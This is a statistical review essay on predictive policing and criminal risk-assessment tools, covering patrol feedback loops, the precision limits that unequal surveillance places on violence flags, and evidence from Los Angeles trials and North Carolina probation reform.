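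Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the true number, but the model still often picked the wrong squares. A district-wide rate does not show which streets have the unreported crimes, and few cities have reporting rates even by district. A much simpler model, a moving average of past crimes in each square, had the same problems.

Akpinar and colleagues did not simulate patrols, so this distortion arises before any feedback from them. It also need not follow the racial pattern of the Oakland study. They cite American research in which victims reported 44% of assaults by one Black person on another, compared with 25–33% of assaults involving other racial combinations. Training a model on victims' reports could therefore send too many patrols to some Black neighbourhoods and too few to other places with just as much crime.

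### Three systems in Baltimore

Critics of forecasting software have seldom compared it with what police would do without it. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under three systems. One was PredPol's algorithm. The other two represented traditional hot-spot policing, in which analysts smooth past crimes into a density map and send officers to the densest areas. One map used the last month of crimes and the other used the last year.

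The researchers ran each system with 40 or 400 officers, with all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and with or without reports from the public, which made eight scenarios. The crimes came from the city's records, starting in 2019. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, two officers had 75%, and so on. In the scenarios with public reports, every crime also had a 40% chance of being reported. Crimes that were detected or reported then went into the next day's forecast.

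The researchers measured accuracy as the share of all crimes that officers detected. To measure fairness between racial groups, they compared Black and white neighbourhoods on their average share of police and on the ratio of each neighbourhood's share of police to its share of crime. To measure fairness between individual neighbourhoods, they calculated the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, for both the number of police and the ratio of police to crime.

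On average over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate system in seven of the eight scenarios. It also had the smallest racial gap in police share in five, and the smallest racial gap relative to crime in six. But its fairness got worse over time in more scenarios than that of the two maps:

| Scenarios (out of 8) in which fairness worsened over time | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
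|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in average police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Semsar and colleagues conclude that most scenarios amplified bias. That holds for the first two rows taken across all three systems, but the racial gap in police share grew in only 8 of the 24 cases. Where a racial gap shrank, patrols were moving towards the group that had fewer police at the start. The researchers suspect that these gaps would have reversed, but they did not run the simulation long enough to find out.

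Inequality usually changed slowest under the one-year map, which fits the urn model, since a new record counts for less when there are more old ones. Inequality between neighbourhoods usually changed fastest under PredPol, while the racial gap in police share usually changed fastest under the one-month map. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate system in six of the eight scenarios, so PredPol's early advantage may not last.

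Amplification wasn't constant, because real crime moves around and a rise in reports from a new area can draw officers away from the old one for a while. The direction of the bias depended on the data as well as the algorithm. In most scenarios that included all crimes, patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods. When the data included only aggravated assaults, PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods.

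The simulation treats the city's crime records as a complete count of crime and gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate. It can therefore show the distortion that patrols add, but not the distortion already in the records. It also assumes that patrols never deter crime.

### What happened on real patrols

Unlike these simulations, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used arrests from real policing, recorded during a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. On randomly chosen days the boxes came from the algorithm that PredPol sells, and on the other days they came from the department's own analyst. Officers did not know which source was used. Isaac writes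 that Brantingham and Mohler had founded PredPol.

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, from 33 to 61 in Foothill, from 34 to 57 in North Hollywood (adjusted for the number of days) and from 102 to 208 in Southwest. Reported crime was also higher in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in Foothill. Total arrests in each division did not change significantly, and neither did the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested.

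The trial could have detected a large shift in who was arrested, but not a modest one. In the Southwest boxes, 71 of 102 arrests on analyst days were of Black people, compared with 158 of 208 on algorithm days. The share rose from 70% to 76%, but with so few arrests the data fit anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 17. Isaac reanalysed the figures per head of population and concluded that the algorithm had significantly raised arrests of Black residents. However, the significance tests appear to treat rates per 100,000 people as numbers of arrests, which makes a small number of arrests look like much stronger evidence than it is.

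The trial was also a poor test of the feedback loop. The algorithm trained on reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, so arrests could not feed back into it directly. The algorithm's maps and the analysts' maps drew on the same department's records and alternated within the same divisions. Any distortion that patrols added to those records could have affected both and cancelled out in the comparison. Because analysts also sent officers to hot spots, the trial had no days without targeted patrols. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether arrests were already biased or whether stops and searches increased. They limit their conclusion to this kind of forecast, and are more pessimistic about programs that train on arrests or on offences where officers have discretion.

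Other field evidence suggests that patrols do not always produce many arrests. In a randomised trial in Pittsburgh that Akpinar and colleagues describe, officers made only four arrests during 20,000 hot-spot patrols, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. In such a place, patrols would lead to very few new arrests.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied patrols under PredPol in an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019 the police added burglaries to the crimes used to generate their daytime boxes. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes but stopped sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the extra patrols. The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes. Recorded traffic incidents also appeared to rise.

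Racial disparities in arrests widened for serious violent crime because arrests of white people fell. They also widened for traffic incidents, apparently because arrests of Black people rose, though that evidence is weaker. Jabri did not test whether the forecasts drifted over time, but the results show that real patrols can raise or lower the number of recorded offences. Successful patrols would lower an area's forecast and send officers elsewhere if the program were trained on burglary and robbery, but could raise the forecast and bring officers back if it were trained on traffic offences.

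## Does unequal surveillance cap how precise a prediction can be?

A fixed gap in the records is enough to produce Pollanen's surveillance ceiling, even without a feedback loop. But precision would be a problem for violence flags even if police watched everyone equally, because violent re-arrest is rare.

### The limit from rarity

Rearranging the formula for the odds that a flag is right (base-rate odds × likelihood ratio) gives the likelihood ratio a tool needs to reach a chosen precision α at a base rate π:

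likelihood ratio ≥ α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π.

For a flag to be right half the time, the first factor is 1, and the required likelihood ratio equals the odds against the outcome. At a base rate of 3%, those odds are 97 to 3, so the tool must flag future offenders at about 32 times the rate it flags everyone else. Among 1,000 defendants, 30 would be future offenders and 970 would not. A tool that flagged 20 of the 30 could flag at most 20 of the 970.

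Pollanen calculates the likelihood ratio required at other base rates:

| Base rate | For a flag to be right 25% of the time | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32.3 | 97 |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 147 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |

The 50% column corresponds to the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not". In a 1982 survey, federal judges put that standard at about 55% on average, and "clear and convincing evidence" at about 75%. US federal courts need clear and convincing evidence that someone is dangerous to detain them before trial on that ground. Pollanen uses these standards as an analogy and does not claim that the law requires any particular precision. A reader who would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent offence can use the 25% column, where the required ratio at a 3% base rate is 10.8.

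The limit is arithmetic, so it applies to a judge's own predictions as much as to software. It is much less severe for common outcomes. Between 20% and 30% of defendants are re-arrested for something, and at those base rates a flag needs a likelihood ratio of only 2.3 to 4 to be right half the time.

### How strong are current flags?

Pollanen estimates that current tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. The only one measured directly is the 4.3 for COMPAS, which has a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 5.8. Pollanen infers the rest of the range from the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to have the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1. For violent recidivism, Pollanen cites a review of 19 instruments that found a median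 AUC of 0.68, and a statewide validation of the PSA found 0.64 to 0.66.

Other studies report similar figures. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 validation studies of 11 tools. In the larger independent studies, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Tools tended to look better in small samples or when their developers had co-written the study. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson) found AUCs of 0.58 to 0.69 in 22,387 felony cases in New Mexico.

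An AUC averages over all possible thresholds, so it does not determine the likelihood ratio at any one of them. Most of the studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed reported only the AUC. It can be roughly converted to a likelihood ratio if the scores of people who have the outcome and people who do not each follow a bell curve of the same width. Under that assumption, at the false positive rate of the COMPAS violence flag (9.2%), AUCs of 0.57 and 0.75 correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.5 and 3.8. The estimate of 2 to 6 therefore looks fair, though perhaps a little high. Flagging only people with the most extreme scores can raise the ratio, but it misses most of the violence.

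The most serious objection is that the true base rate of violence among all defendants may be above 3%, because the released defendants on whom developers test these tools are probably less dangerous than the people courts detain. Pollanen describes this as making the analysis conservative, but a higher base rate lowers the required likelihood ratio, so the figure of 32 would be too strict. Even doubling the base rate to 6% would still leave a required ratio of about 16, well above the top of the estimated range. Pollanen also cites a study of randomly assigned judges in which releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by only about half a percentage point.

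### A lower ceiling for the more-policed group

The rarity of the outcome limits precision in every group, and the surveillance ceiling lowers it further in one group. Below, a "future offender" is anyone who later has the outcome, and a "non-offender" is anyone who does not, so in a model of violence, a non-offender may well use drugs or drive without a licence.

Pollanen's theorem describes each person by a set of yes-or-no markers, such as an earlier conviction or a missed court date, and makes these assumptions:

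- Both groups have the same base rate.
- A future offender has the same chance of carrying each marker in either group. In the numerical example, that chance is 68%.
- A non-offender has a higher chance of carrying each marker in the more-policed group. In the example, it is 35%, against 15% in the less-policed group.
- Among people with the same group and the same outcome, each marker is independent of the others.
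- The tool counts markers and flags everyone who has at least some fixed number of them, m, which is the same in both groups.
- The data record the outcome correctly.

Future offenders have the same distribution of markers in both groups, so the same share of them reaches the threshold m in each, and recall is equal.

Each marker has a 35% chance of appearing on a non-offender's record in the more-policed group and a 15% chance in the less-policed group. If we delete each marker on a more-policed non-offender's record with a probability of 4/7, the 35% chance falls to 15%, and the record becomes statistically the same as one from the less-policed group. Deleting markers never raises a count, so a smaller share of non-offenders reaches m in the less-policed group, whatever m is, and its false positive rate is lower.

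With equal recall and a higher false positive rate, the more-policed group has a lower likelihood ratio, which means lower precision when base rates are equal. This is true at every cut-off, so the highest precision the more-policed group can reach is also lower than the other group's.

Pollanen reaches the same conclusion using the theory of large deviations, which describes how fast the chance of an unlikely average shrinks as more items are averaged. Pollanen also shows that if the cut-off is a fixed share of the markers, above 35%, the more-policed group's false positive rate becomes exponentially larger than the other group's as the number of markers grows.

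None of these steps depends on why non-offenders in one group have more markers. Heavier policing would have this effect, but so would more petty offending by people who never turn violent. The theorem describes how unequal records affect precision, but estimating how much of the inequality comes from policing requires evidence such as the comparison of drug sellers and drug arrests in Seattle.

For a numerical example, Pollanen uses ten markers, drops the independence assumption and gives the markers a correlation of 0.2:

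| | Less-policed group | More-policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a non-offender has a given marker | 15% | 35% |
| Recall | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| Precision at a 3% base rate | 64% | 11% |
| People detained for each violent offence prevented | 1.6 | 9.1 |

The last row is 1 divided by the precision and assumes that detention always prevents the predicted offence. When the same tool is applied in the same way to two equally violent groups, its positive predictions are right nearly two times in three for one group and one time in nine for the other.

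The inputs are invented, and one of the resulting likelihood ratios, 56.7, is more than nine times the top of the range for current tools. The more-policed group's ratio of 4.2 is almost exactly that of COMPAS. If real tools have ratios of 2 to 6 overall, their markers must be much noisier than the example's 15% and 68%, even for people the police seldom watch, and the real gap between groups is likely to be much smaller than sixfold. Pollanen also leaves out the cut-off and the exact form of the correlation, so nobody can reproduce the table exactly.

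### Could a better model beat the count?

The theorem covers only tools that count markers. A machine-learning model could weight the markers differently or find predictive combinations of them, so the ceiling might apply only to crude point scores.

A result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 largely rules this out. Each possible record has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that exact record is among future offenders than among non-offenders. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, flagging records from the highest ratio to the lowest gives the highest possible recall at any given false positive rate.

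Suppose that ten markers are independent, with the example's probabilities for the more-policed group. A record with exactly seven markers is then about 12.5 times as common among future offenders as among non-offenders, and a record with exactly six is about 3.2 times as common. Flagging one more percentage point of non-offenders at seven markers therefore also catches about 12.5 percentage points of future offenders, compared with 3.2 at six. If a model flags some people with six markers but passes over some with seven, it could flag fewer people with six and more with seven, and so catch more future offenders with no extra wrong flags. A rule that flags people in descending order of this ratio can't be improved this way.

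*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, proves the lemma by another route. For any likelihood-ratio rule, one can weight the two kinds of error so that no other rule has a lower total weighted error. A rule with no more false positives and higher recall would have a lower total, which is a contradiction. The textbook defines the ROC curve as the best recall that any predictor can reach at each false positive rate. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) explains that the curve for likelihood-ratio rules lies on or above the results of every other rule.

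In the model with independent markers, counting markers already ranks people in this order. Each extra marker multiplies a record's likelihood ratio by the same factor, about 3.9 in the more-policed group and 12 in the less-policed one, so within each group a higher count always means a higher ratio. A neural network trained on unlimited data from the same ten markers would also rank people by how many they had. Telling the network which group a person belongs to would not improve its ranking within that group, because that information is the same for every member. Rescaling the scores to match observed frequencies would not help either, since it keeps people in the same order.

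Real markers are not equally informative, so the best rule for a real tool would weight them. The lemma still applies, but the ratios become harder to estimate. The lemma also identifies the best rule only for each group separately, so it doesn't establish whether a difference in the groups' records always makes one group's best rule worse than the other's.

### Noisy copies

The statistician David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) gives a way to compare "experiments", meaning sources of data about an unknown fact. A criminal record is an experiment in this sense if it bears on whether someone will be violent. One experiment is at least as informative as another if it can match every result the other can achieve, in every possible decision problem. Blackwell proved that an experiment is at least as informative as any version of itself with random noise added, provided that the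 noise does not depend on the unknown fact. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, calls the noisy version a "garbling", which is the standard term.

The proof works because someone who has the clean data can always add the noise, then do whatever the holder of the noisy data would have done, and get the same results. The holder of the clean data therefore never has to do worse.

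The more-policed group's records in the example turn out to be a garbling of the less-policed group's. Start with records from the less-policed group. Delete each marker that is present with a probability of 12.1%, and add each marker that is absent with a probability of 25.7%, treating future offenders and non-offenders alike. Among future offenders, the share with a given marker stays where it was:

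0.68 × 0.879 + 0.32 × 0.257 = 0.68.

Among non-offenders, it rises from 15% to 35%:

0.15 × 0.879 + 0.85 × 0.257 = 0.35.

These figures match the more-policed group's, so any model would have the same recall and false positive rate on the less-policed group's scrambled records as on the more-policed group's records. A model that used the unscrambled records could do better. The less-policed group's advantage does not depend on counting markers, and no model, however complex, can reverse it while the markers have these probabilities.

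Blackwell extended the result from one marker to any number of independent ones, so it applies to the whole record. He also showed that one yes-or-no marker is more informative than another if its presence raises the odds of the outcome by at least as much and its absence lowers them by at least as much. In the less-policed group, a marker's presence multiplies the odds of violence by 4.5 and its absence multiplies them by 0.38. In the more-policed group, the figures are 1.9 and 0.49, so a marker is more informative in the less-policed group. This holds for any probabilities that satisfy the theorem's assumptions, as long as markers are more common among future offenders than among non-offenders in both groups.

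In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) showed that when there are only two possible facts, here violence or no violence, any comparison of two experiments depends only on their rates of the two kinds of error. *Channel Polarization through the Lens of Blackwell Measures* (2018) gives the modern form, in which one source is at least as informative as another exactly when the set of error rates it can reach contains the other's set. So if the less-policed group has better records in Blackwell's sense, its ROC curve is at least as high at every point, and its advantage extends to decisions about supervision or release conditions as well as detention.

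Scrambling with random noise is a way of proving that two sets of records are equivalent, not something done to real court files. The conclusion is only as reliable as the probabilities that go into it.

### What kind of cap is it?

The 11% in the example is the precision at one cut-off, which catches 62.4% of future offenders, so it is not a limit the group can never exceed, as "maximum achievable precision" suggests. If the ten markers were independent, a tool that flagged only people with all ten would be right about 96% of the time in the more-policed group, but it would catch only 2% of future offenders. In the less-policed group, a cut-off of six markers would be right about 95% of the time and catch 81%.

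The cap therefore applies to precision at a given recall. To catch any given share of each group's future offenders, the tool must wrongly flag more people in the more-policed group. Comparing precision between groups is not very informative unless recall is the same in both.

A larger limit concerns the number of markers. The table below assumes that the markers are independent and that the tool flags anyone with at least 60% of them. It uses the probabilities and the 3% base rate from the example.

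| Number of markers | Recall, both groups | Precision, less-policed group | Precision, more-policed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 95% | 21% |
| 20 | 84% | over 99.9% | 57% |
| 40 | 89% | over 99.9% | 96% |

The cap disappears with enough independent markers. The share of markers a person has settles close to its expected value, which is 68% for future offenders, 35% for non-offenders in the more-policed group and 15% for non-offenders in the other. A cut-off at 60% then separates future offenders almost perfectly from non-offenders in both groups. Pollanen proved that the ratio between the groups' false positive rates grows exponentially, but by 40 markers only one in a thousand non-offenders is wrongly flagged in the more-policed group, and practically none in the other.

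Real tools never get near this, because their markers overlap. A prison sentence implies a conviction, and a conviction usually implies an arrest. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found more generally, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly.

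In the simplest case, n equally accurate estimates whose errors all have the same correlation r with each other are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, ten are worth about 3.6, and even an unlimited number are worth only 5.

The formula is for averages of numerical estimates, so it's only a rough guide to a count of markers, but it matches the example surprisingly well. If a tool uses four independent markers and flags anyone with at least three, recall is 62%. The false positive rate is 1.2% in the less-policed group and 12.6% in the more-policed group, and precision is 61% and 13% respectively. Pollanen's ten correlated markers gave precision of 64% and 11%, so they are about as informative as four independent ones. With five independent markers, the most that the formula allows, flagging people with at least four would be right 22% of the time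 in the more-policed group and would catch just under half of its future offenders. Adding more items from the same criminal history would not improve a tool much.

The size of the cap in a real tool therefore depends on how strongly its markers correlate among people with the same outcome. Pollanen chose the correlation of 0.2 for illustration and did not measure it in any tool.

### When future offenders gain markers too

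The most questionable assumption is that future offenders have the same markers in both groups. If police stop and search more people in one neighbourhood, they will presumably add markers to the records of violent residents as well as harmless ones.

Pollanen works through a variant in which future offenders in the more-policed group have each marker with a probability of 75% instead of 68%. The tool then catches about 72% of them, up from 62.4%. Precision in that group rises from 11% to roughly 13%, which narrows the gap in precision from about sixfold to about fivefold. The gap in likelihood ratios narrows from about 13-fold to about 12-fold.

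At that cut-off, extra markers on future offenders cannot raise precision much further. Even if the tool flagged every future offender, a false positive rate of 14.8% would limit the likelihood ratio to 6.8 (1 ÷ 0.148) and precision to 17%. Precision could exceed that only with a higher cut-off, which fewer non-offenders would reach.

But Blackwell's test shows that the variant is close to the point where neither group's records would be better for every decision. In the more-policed group, the absence of a marker now multiplies the odds of violence by 0.385 (0.25 ÷ 0.65), which is barely weaker evidence of safety than the 0.376 in the less-policed group. If future offenders in the more-policed group had each marker with a probability above about 75.5%, a missing marker would be stronger evidence of safety there than in the less-policed group. The less-policed group's records would still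 be better for finding the few most dangerous people, because the presence of a marker is stronger evidence of violence there. But the more-policed group's records could be better for choosing the safest people to release, because a clean record is more reassuring when police are watching closely.

To reach that point in the example, future offenders would need only about 11% more markers than their counterparts in the less-policed group, while non-offenders have 133% more. So the theorem's direction is secure for decisions that depend on a long record, but much less so for decisions that depend on a short one. Which case is more realistic depends on how policing adds markers to each kind of record. Pollanen does not estimate this and calls for research comparing likelihood ratios between groups with different exposure to enforcement.

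### Inputs from outside the record

The Neyman-Pearson and Blackwell arguments hold the inputs fixed. They rule out a better use of the same markers, but new information could still improve predictions. For instance, a fact that does not come from contact with the police could raise precision in both groups.

A second fact about a person would have to be very strong to raise precision to 50%. Suppose a tool counts a person as high risk only when two flags both apply. If the flags are independent among people with the same outcome, their likelihood ratios multiply. In the example, the more-policed group's flag has a ratio of 4.2, but at a 3% base rate it needs 32.3 to be right half the time. The second flag would therefore need a ratio of about 7.7, which Pollanen estimates is stronger than any current tool's entire score. The combined flag would also miss everyone whom either flag missed.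 Pollanen opposes more invasive data collection and sees a danger that these results will encourage it.

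## Which group is predicted worse, the more policed or the less policed?

In Pollanen's theorem, the more-policed group has the less informative records. But closer policing also catches more real offences, which makes records more complete. A tool may then predict the less-policed group worse, because it cannot distinguish people with no past offences from people whose offences were never recorded. Some models assume which group has the less informative records. For example, *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) assumes that measurement error always lowers the likelihood ratio in the disadvantaged group. A model must include both effects of policing on records to allow for either group being predicted worse.

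### Missed offences and spurious records

Let d be the chance that a past offence leaves a record, and f the chance that a person without a past offence has a record. "Past offence" here means conduct relevant to the outcome the tool predicts. So f covers wrongful arrests and records of irrelevant matters, such as an unpaid court fee in a model of violence. More policing can raise both d and f.

Suppose that 10% of each group are future offenders, that 60% of future offenders and 20% of other people have a past offence, and that the tool flags anyone with a record. Suppose also that d and f depend on a person's group and past conduct but not on what the person will do later. Then

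recall = 0.6d + 0.4f

false positive rate = 0.2d + 0.8f.

In 1,000 people there are 100 future offenders and 900 others. The table compares a less-policed group with two versions of a more-policed one.

| | Less policed (d = 0.5, f = 0) | More policed, no spurious records (d = 0.9, f = 0) | More policed, with spurious records (d = 0.9, f = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future offenders with a record | 30 | 54 | 66 |
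| Others with a record | 90 | 162 | 378 |
| Likelihood ratio of a record | 3 | 3 | 1.57 |
| Precision | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| Likelihood ratio of a clean record | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Share of people with a clean record who offend | 8.0% | 5.9% | 6.1% |

When f is zero, d cancels out of the likelihood ratio (0.6d ÷ 0.2d = 3), so a record is equally strong evidence of future offending however many offences the police miss. But the more offences they miss, the weaker a clean record is as evidence that someone will not offend. The likelihood ratio for a clean record is the chance of having one among future offenders divided by the chance among everyone else, and the further it falls below 1, the stronger the evidence. In the less-policed group, half of all past offences are missing from the records, so a clean record is weak evidence.

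The tool's precision is 25% in both groups, but it catches 54 future offenders in the more-policed group and only 30 in the less-policed group, because the more-policed group has fuller records. To catch 54 in the less-policed group, it would have to flag 24 of the 70 future offenders with clean records. It cannot tell those 70 apart from the 810 other people with clean records, so it would also have to flag about 278 of the others, and its precision would drop to about 13%. If no records are spurious, the tool therefore predicts the more-policed group better.

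Spurious records partly change this. With f at 0.3, a record is much weaker evidence of danger in the more-policed group than in the less-policed group, but a clean record is still better evidence of safety. Which group is predicted better therefore depends on what share of future offenders the tool has to catch. It makes fewer wrong flags in the less-policed group if the target is below 44%, and fewer in the more-policed group if the target is higher.

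Dividing recall and the false positive rate by d shows that the likelihood ratio of a record depends on policing only through f/d. The ratio of a clean record depends only on (1 − d)/(1 − f). If closer policing raises d and f in the same proportion, flags are as precise as before. Suppose d = 0.5 and f = 0.05 in the table's less-policed group, and d = 0.9 in the more-policed group. Precision is then lower in the more-policed group only if its f is above 0.09, but its f would have to reach 0.8 for a clean record to be as weak evidence against future offending as it is in the less-policed group. The surveillance ceiling is the case in which f is higher in the more-policed group but d is not. If d were higher too, future offenders there would also have more markers.

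### When offences leave no record

*The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) examines how a low d affects a trained model. Its main example is child welfare. US agencies can see medical claims for families on public insurance but not for families with private insurance, so a private patient's missing claims look the same as no treatment. Police records have the same defect, since a man who committed a crime but was never arrested looks the same as a man who committed none.

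In their model, the outcome y is a linear function of a true feature z, so y = α + βz. The developer sees x, which equals z with a probability that depends on the group and is 0 otherwise. Nothing marks which zeros are false. If z has the same distribution in both groups and m is the overall share of correct entries, a regression of y on x gives

estimated slope = β × Var(z) / (E[z²] − m × E[z]²),

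where E stands for the average. The estimate equals β when m is 1 and, unless the average of z is zero, shrinks as m falls.

Suppose the two groups are the same size, half of each group has two past offences and half has none, and each offence adds one point to a person's true risk. Police have the full history of 90% of offenders in the more-policed group and 50% in the less-policed group, so m is 0.7. The average of z is 1, its variance is 1 and the average of z² is 2, so the slope is 1/1.3, or 0.77 instead of 1. The slope is below 1 because 65% of people have an empty record, but some of them have two past offences. People with an empty record have an average risk of 0.46, not 0, so the line starts too high and climbs too slowly.

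Missing entries distort the coefficients in training, and the tool then applies those coefficients to new people whose own entries may also be missing. In this example, an offender with an unrecorded history scores 0.46 instead of 2, and the less-policed group has five times as many such people. The model predicts that group worse, with an average squared error of 0.70, compared with 0.22 in the more-policed group. But it also rates the more-policed group as more dangerous. The average score is 1.15 in the more-policed group and 0.85 in the less-policed group, although the true average is 1 in both.

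Correcting only the training step makes this gap wider. With the true slope of 1, an empty record scores 0, and the group averages become 0.5 and 0.9. When Akpinar and colleagues trained a model only on people with non-zero entries, it recovered the true coefficients, but the gap between groups also grew.

Real models have several features. When one is incomplete, its coefficient shrinks but keeps its sign, and some of its weight shifts to complete features that correlate with it. Whether the group with more missing entries gets too few or too many flags depends on how the features relate. If the incomplete feature and its correlates all push risk in the same direction, a missing entry pulls a person's score towards the average, so fewer people in that group reach a high threshold. If the features offset each other strongly enough, missing entries can spread the scores out and produce too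 many flags. The proof assumes a single incomplete feature, normal distributions and no true difference between the groups.

Akpinar and colleagues tested which of these happens in practice by deleting entries from real data. They used the COMPAS data on 7,214 people, generated outcomes from a linear model so that they knew the truth, and set between 10% and 90% of one group's entries to zero, one feature at a time. They then compared the group's share of the highest scores with its share under complete data. When they deleted a group's prior offences, too few of its members were flagged, and the shortfall grew with the number of deletions, whichever group they chose. Deleting education or working hours had the same effect in census data on 195,665 Californians, where the task was to predict income.

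They also used a US county's records of 39,365 births, with real outcomes, to predict which children would enter foster care within three years. They deleted mental and behavioural health entries for families without public insurance. When the model flagged 10% or fewer of all families, it flagged publicly insured families about 10% more often than before the deletion. Black families, who were more often publicly insured, accounted for part of the increase.

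The only clear exception was age in the COMPAS data. Young defendants re-offend more, and a deleted age became 0, so the group with deletions got too many flags. Akpinar and colleagues call this case somewhat artificial, since an age of zero is obviously an error. More importantly, they measured who gets flagged, not how often a flag is right. They also treated recorded priors as complete and free of spurious entries, so the experiments show the effect of lowering d while f stays at zero.

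### Random errors that affect everyone equally

Prediction errors can also differ between groups whose records are equally bad. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, studied random noise that is equally likely to raise or lower a feature and has the same size for everyone. They assumed unlimited data and the same true relationship between features and outcome in both groups.

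In one example, the outcome equals the true feature, which averages 1 in one group and 4 in a group half as large. Noise with a variance of 1 in the measured feature lowers the estimated slope from 1 to 8/11. The fitted line passes through the overall average of 2, so each group's average prediction is closer to 2 than its true average is. The lower group's average prediction is 1.27, which is too high, and the higher group's is 3.45, which is too low. More data would not help, because the model is already the best linear predictor from the noisy feature.

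If the developer includes each person's group as an input to the model, the average error in each group disappears. The model then gives people with the same true feature different predictions depending on their group, with a difference of 1.8 points in this example.

Khani and Liang added noise to data on 1,994 US communities, 20,798 law students and 649 secondary-school pupils. The gap between groups' average errors grew where the groups had different averages in the original data, but not between male and female law students, who were similar. So if two groups really differ in past conduct, policing them equally would not equalise the errors as long as the records were noisy.

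Missing arrests can only lower the count, and each false zero erases an entry. Random noise, by contrast, leaves the average record correct and much of the information intact. Treating unequal policing as noise would therefore miss its main effect, which is that one group's records are too short.

### A test with probation rules

Measuring f directly is hard because it requires finding people with a marker and learning what they would have done if left alone. A change in North Carolina law made this possible for one kind of marker, technical violations of probation, which Rose (2021) studied in *Who Gets a Second Chance?* Convicted people on probation live at home under supervision and must follow rules, such as paying fees, reporting to an officer and passing drug tests. Breaking a rule without committing a new crime is a technical violation. Until December 2011, a judge could respond by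 revoking probation and sending the person to jail or prison. After that, judges could generally revoke probation only for new crimes or for fleeing supervision.

In effect, judges had been using rule-breaking to predict future crime. Once the reform stopped most of these revocations, Rose could see how many of the people spared were later arrested. To account for trends in crime, Rose compared them with people on unsupervised probation, whom the reform hardly affected. The comparison covers 546,006 periods of probation and counts arrests in the first year of each.

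Revocations for technical violations fell by 5.3 percentage points, from 15%, and arrests rose by 2.0 points. Dividing the second number by the first gives the precision of the flag, which is about 37%. By race, the results were very different:

| | Non-Black probationers | Black probationers |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in revocations | 3.6 points | 7.4 points |
| Rise in arrests | 2.0 points | 2.3 points |
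| Precision | 56% | 31% |
| Base rate of arrest | 31% | 38% |
| Recall | 7.0% | 6.8% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 9.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.8 | 0.75 |

Rose's estimates are consistent with each other: the last row follows from the two above it, and multiplying it by the base-rate odds reproduces both precision figures. A revocation was moderately good evidence of a coming arrest for non-Black probationers but no evidence for Black probationers. A ratio below 1 would mean that rule-breakers were safer than average, but the estimate is too uncertain to support that (the 31% has a standard error of about 5 points). The 25-point gap in precision is about two and a half times its standard error.

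Recall is almost the same for the two groups, but their false positive rates differ by a factor of more than three. This pattern is very close to what the surveillance ceiling assumes, and it comes from real records instead of invented probabilities. According to Rose's breakdown, the higher revocation rate of Black probationers came almost entirely from people who would not have been arrested.

These figures depend on the assumption that the reform did not change how people behaved. If probationers had committed more crime because the rules were softer, the rise in arrests would overstate precision. Rose found little sign of this, because arrest rates before any rule violation stayed about the same after the reform, and so did violations for drugs and unpaid fees. The two precision figures could be equal only if behaviour had changed a lot, and in opposite directions for the two groups.

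A second complication is that judges could now impose up to 90 days of confinement in place of revocation, which might have prevented some arrests. In the *Online Appendix for "Who Gets a Second Chance?"*, Rose reports that Black people with felony convictions whom the reform spared from revocation were less likely than their white peers to be confined at all, so confinement cannot explain their lower arrest rate. In a separate model of weekly arrest and revocation risks, the two risks were also less closely linked among Black probationers. After accounting for known characteristics, the correlation was 0.2, compared with about 0.33 for others.

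The outcome is still an arrest. Rose notes that if police watch Black probationers more closely, some who offended no more than others will be arrested and so count as correct flags. The true gap in precision would then be larger than the table shows.

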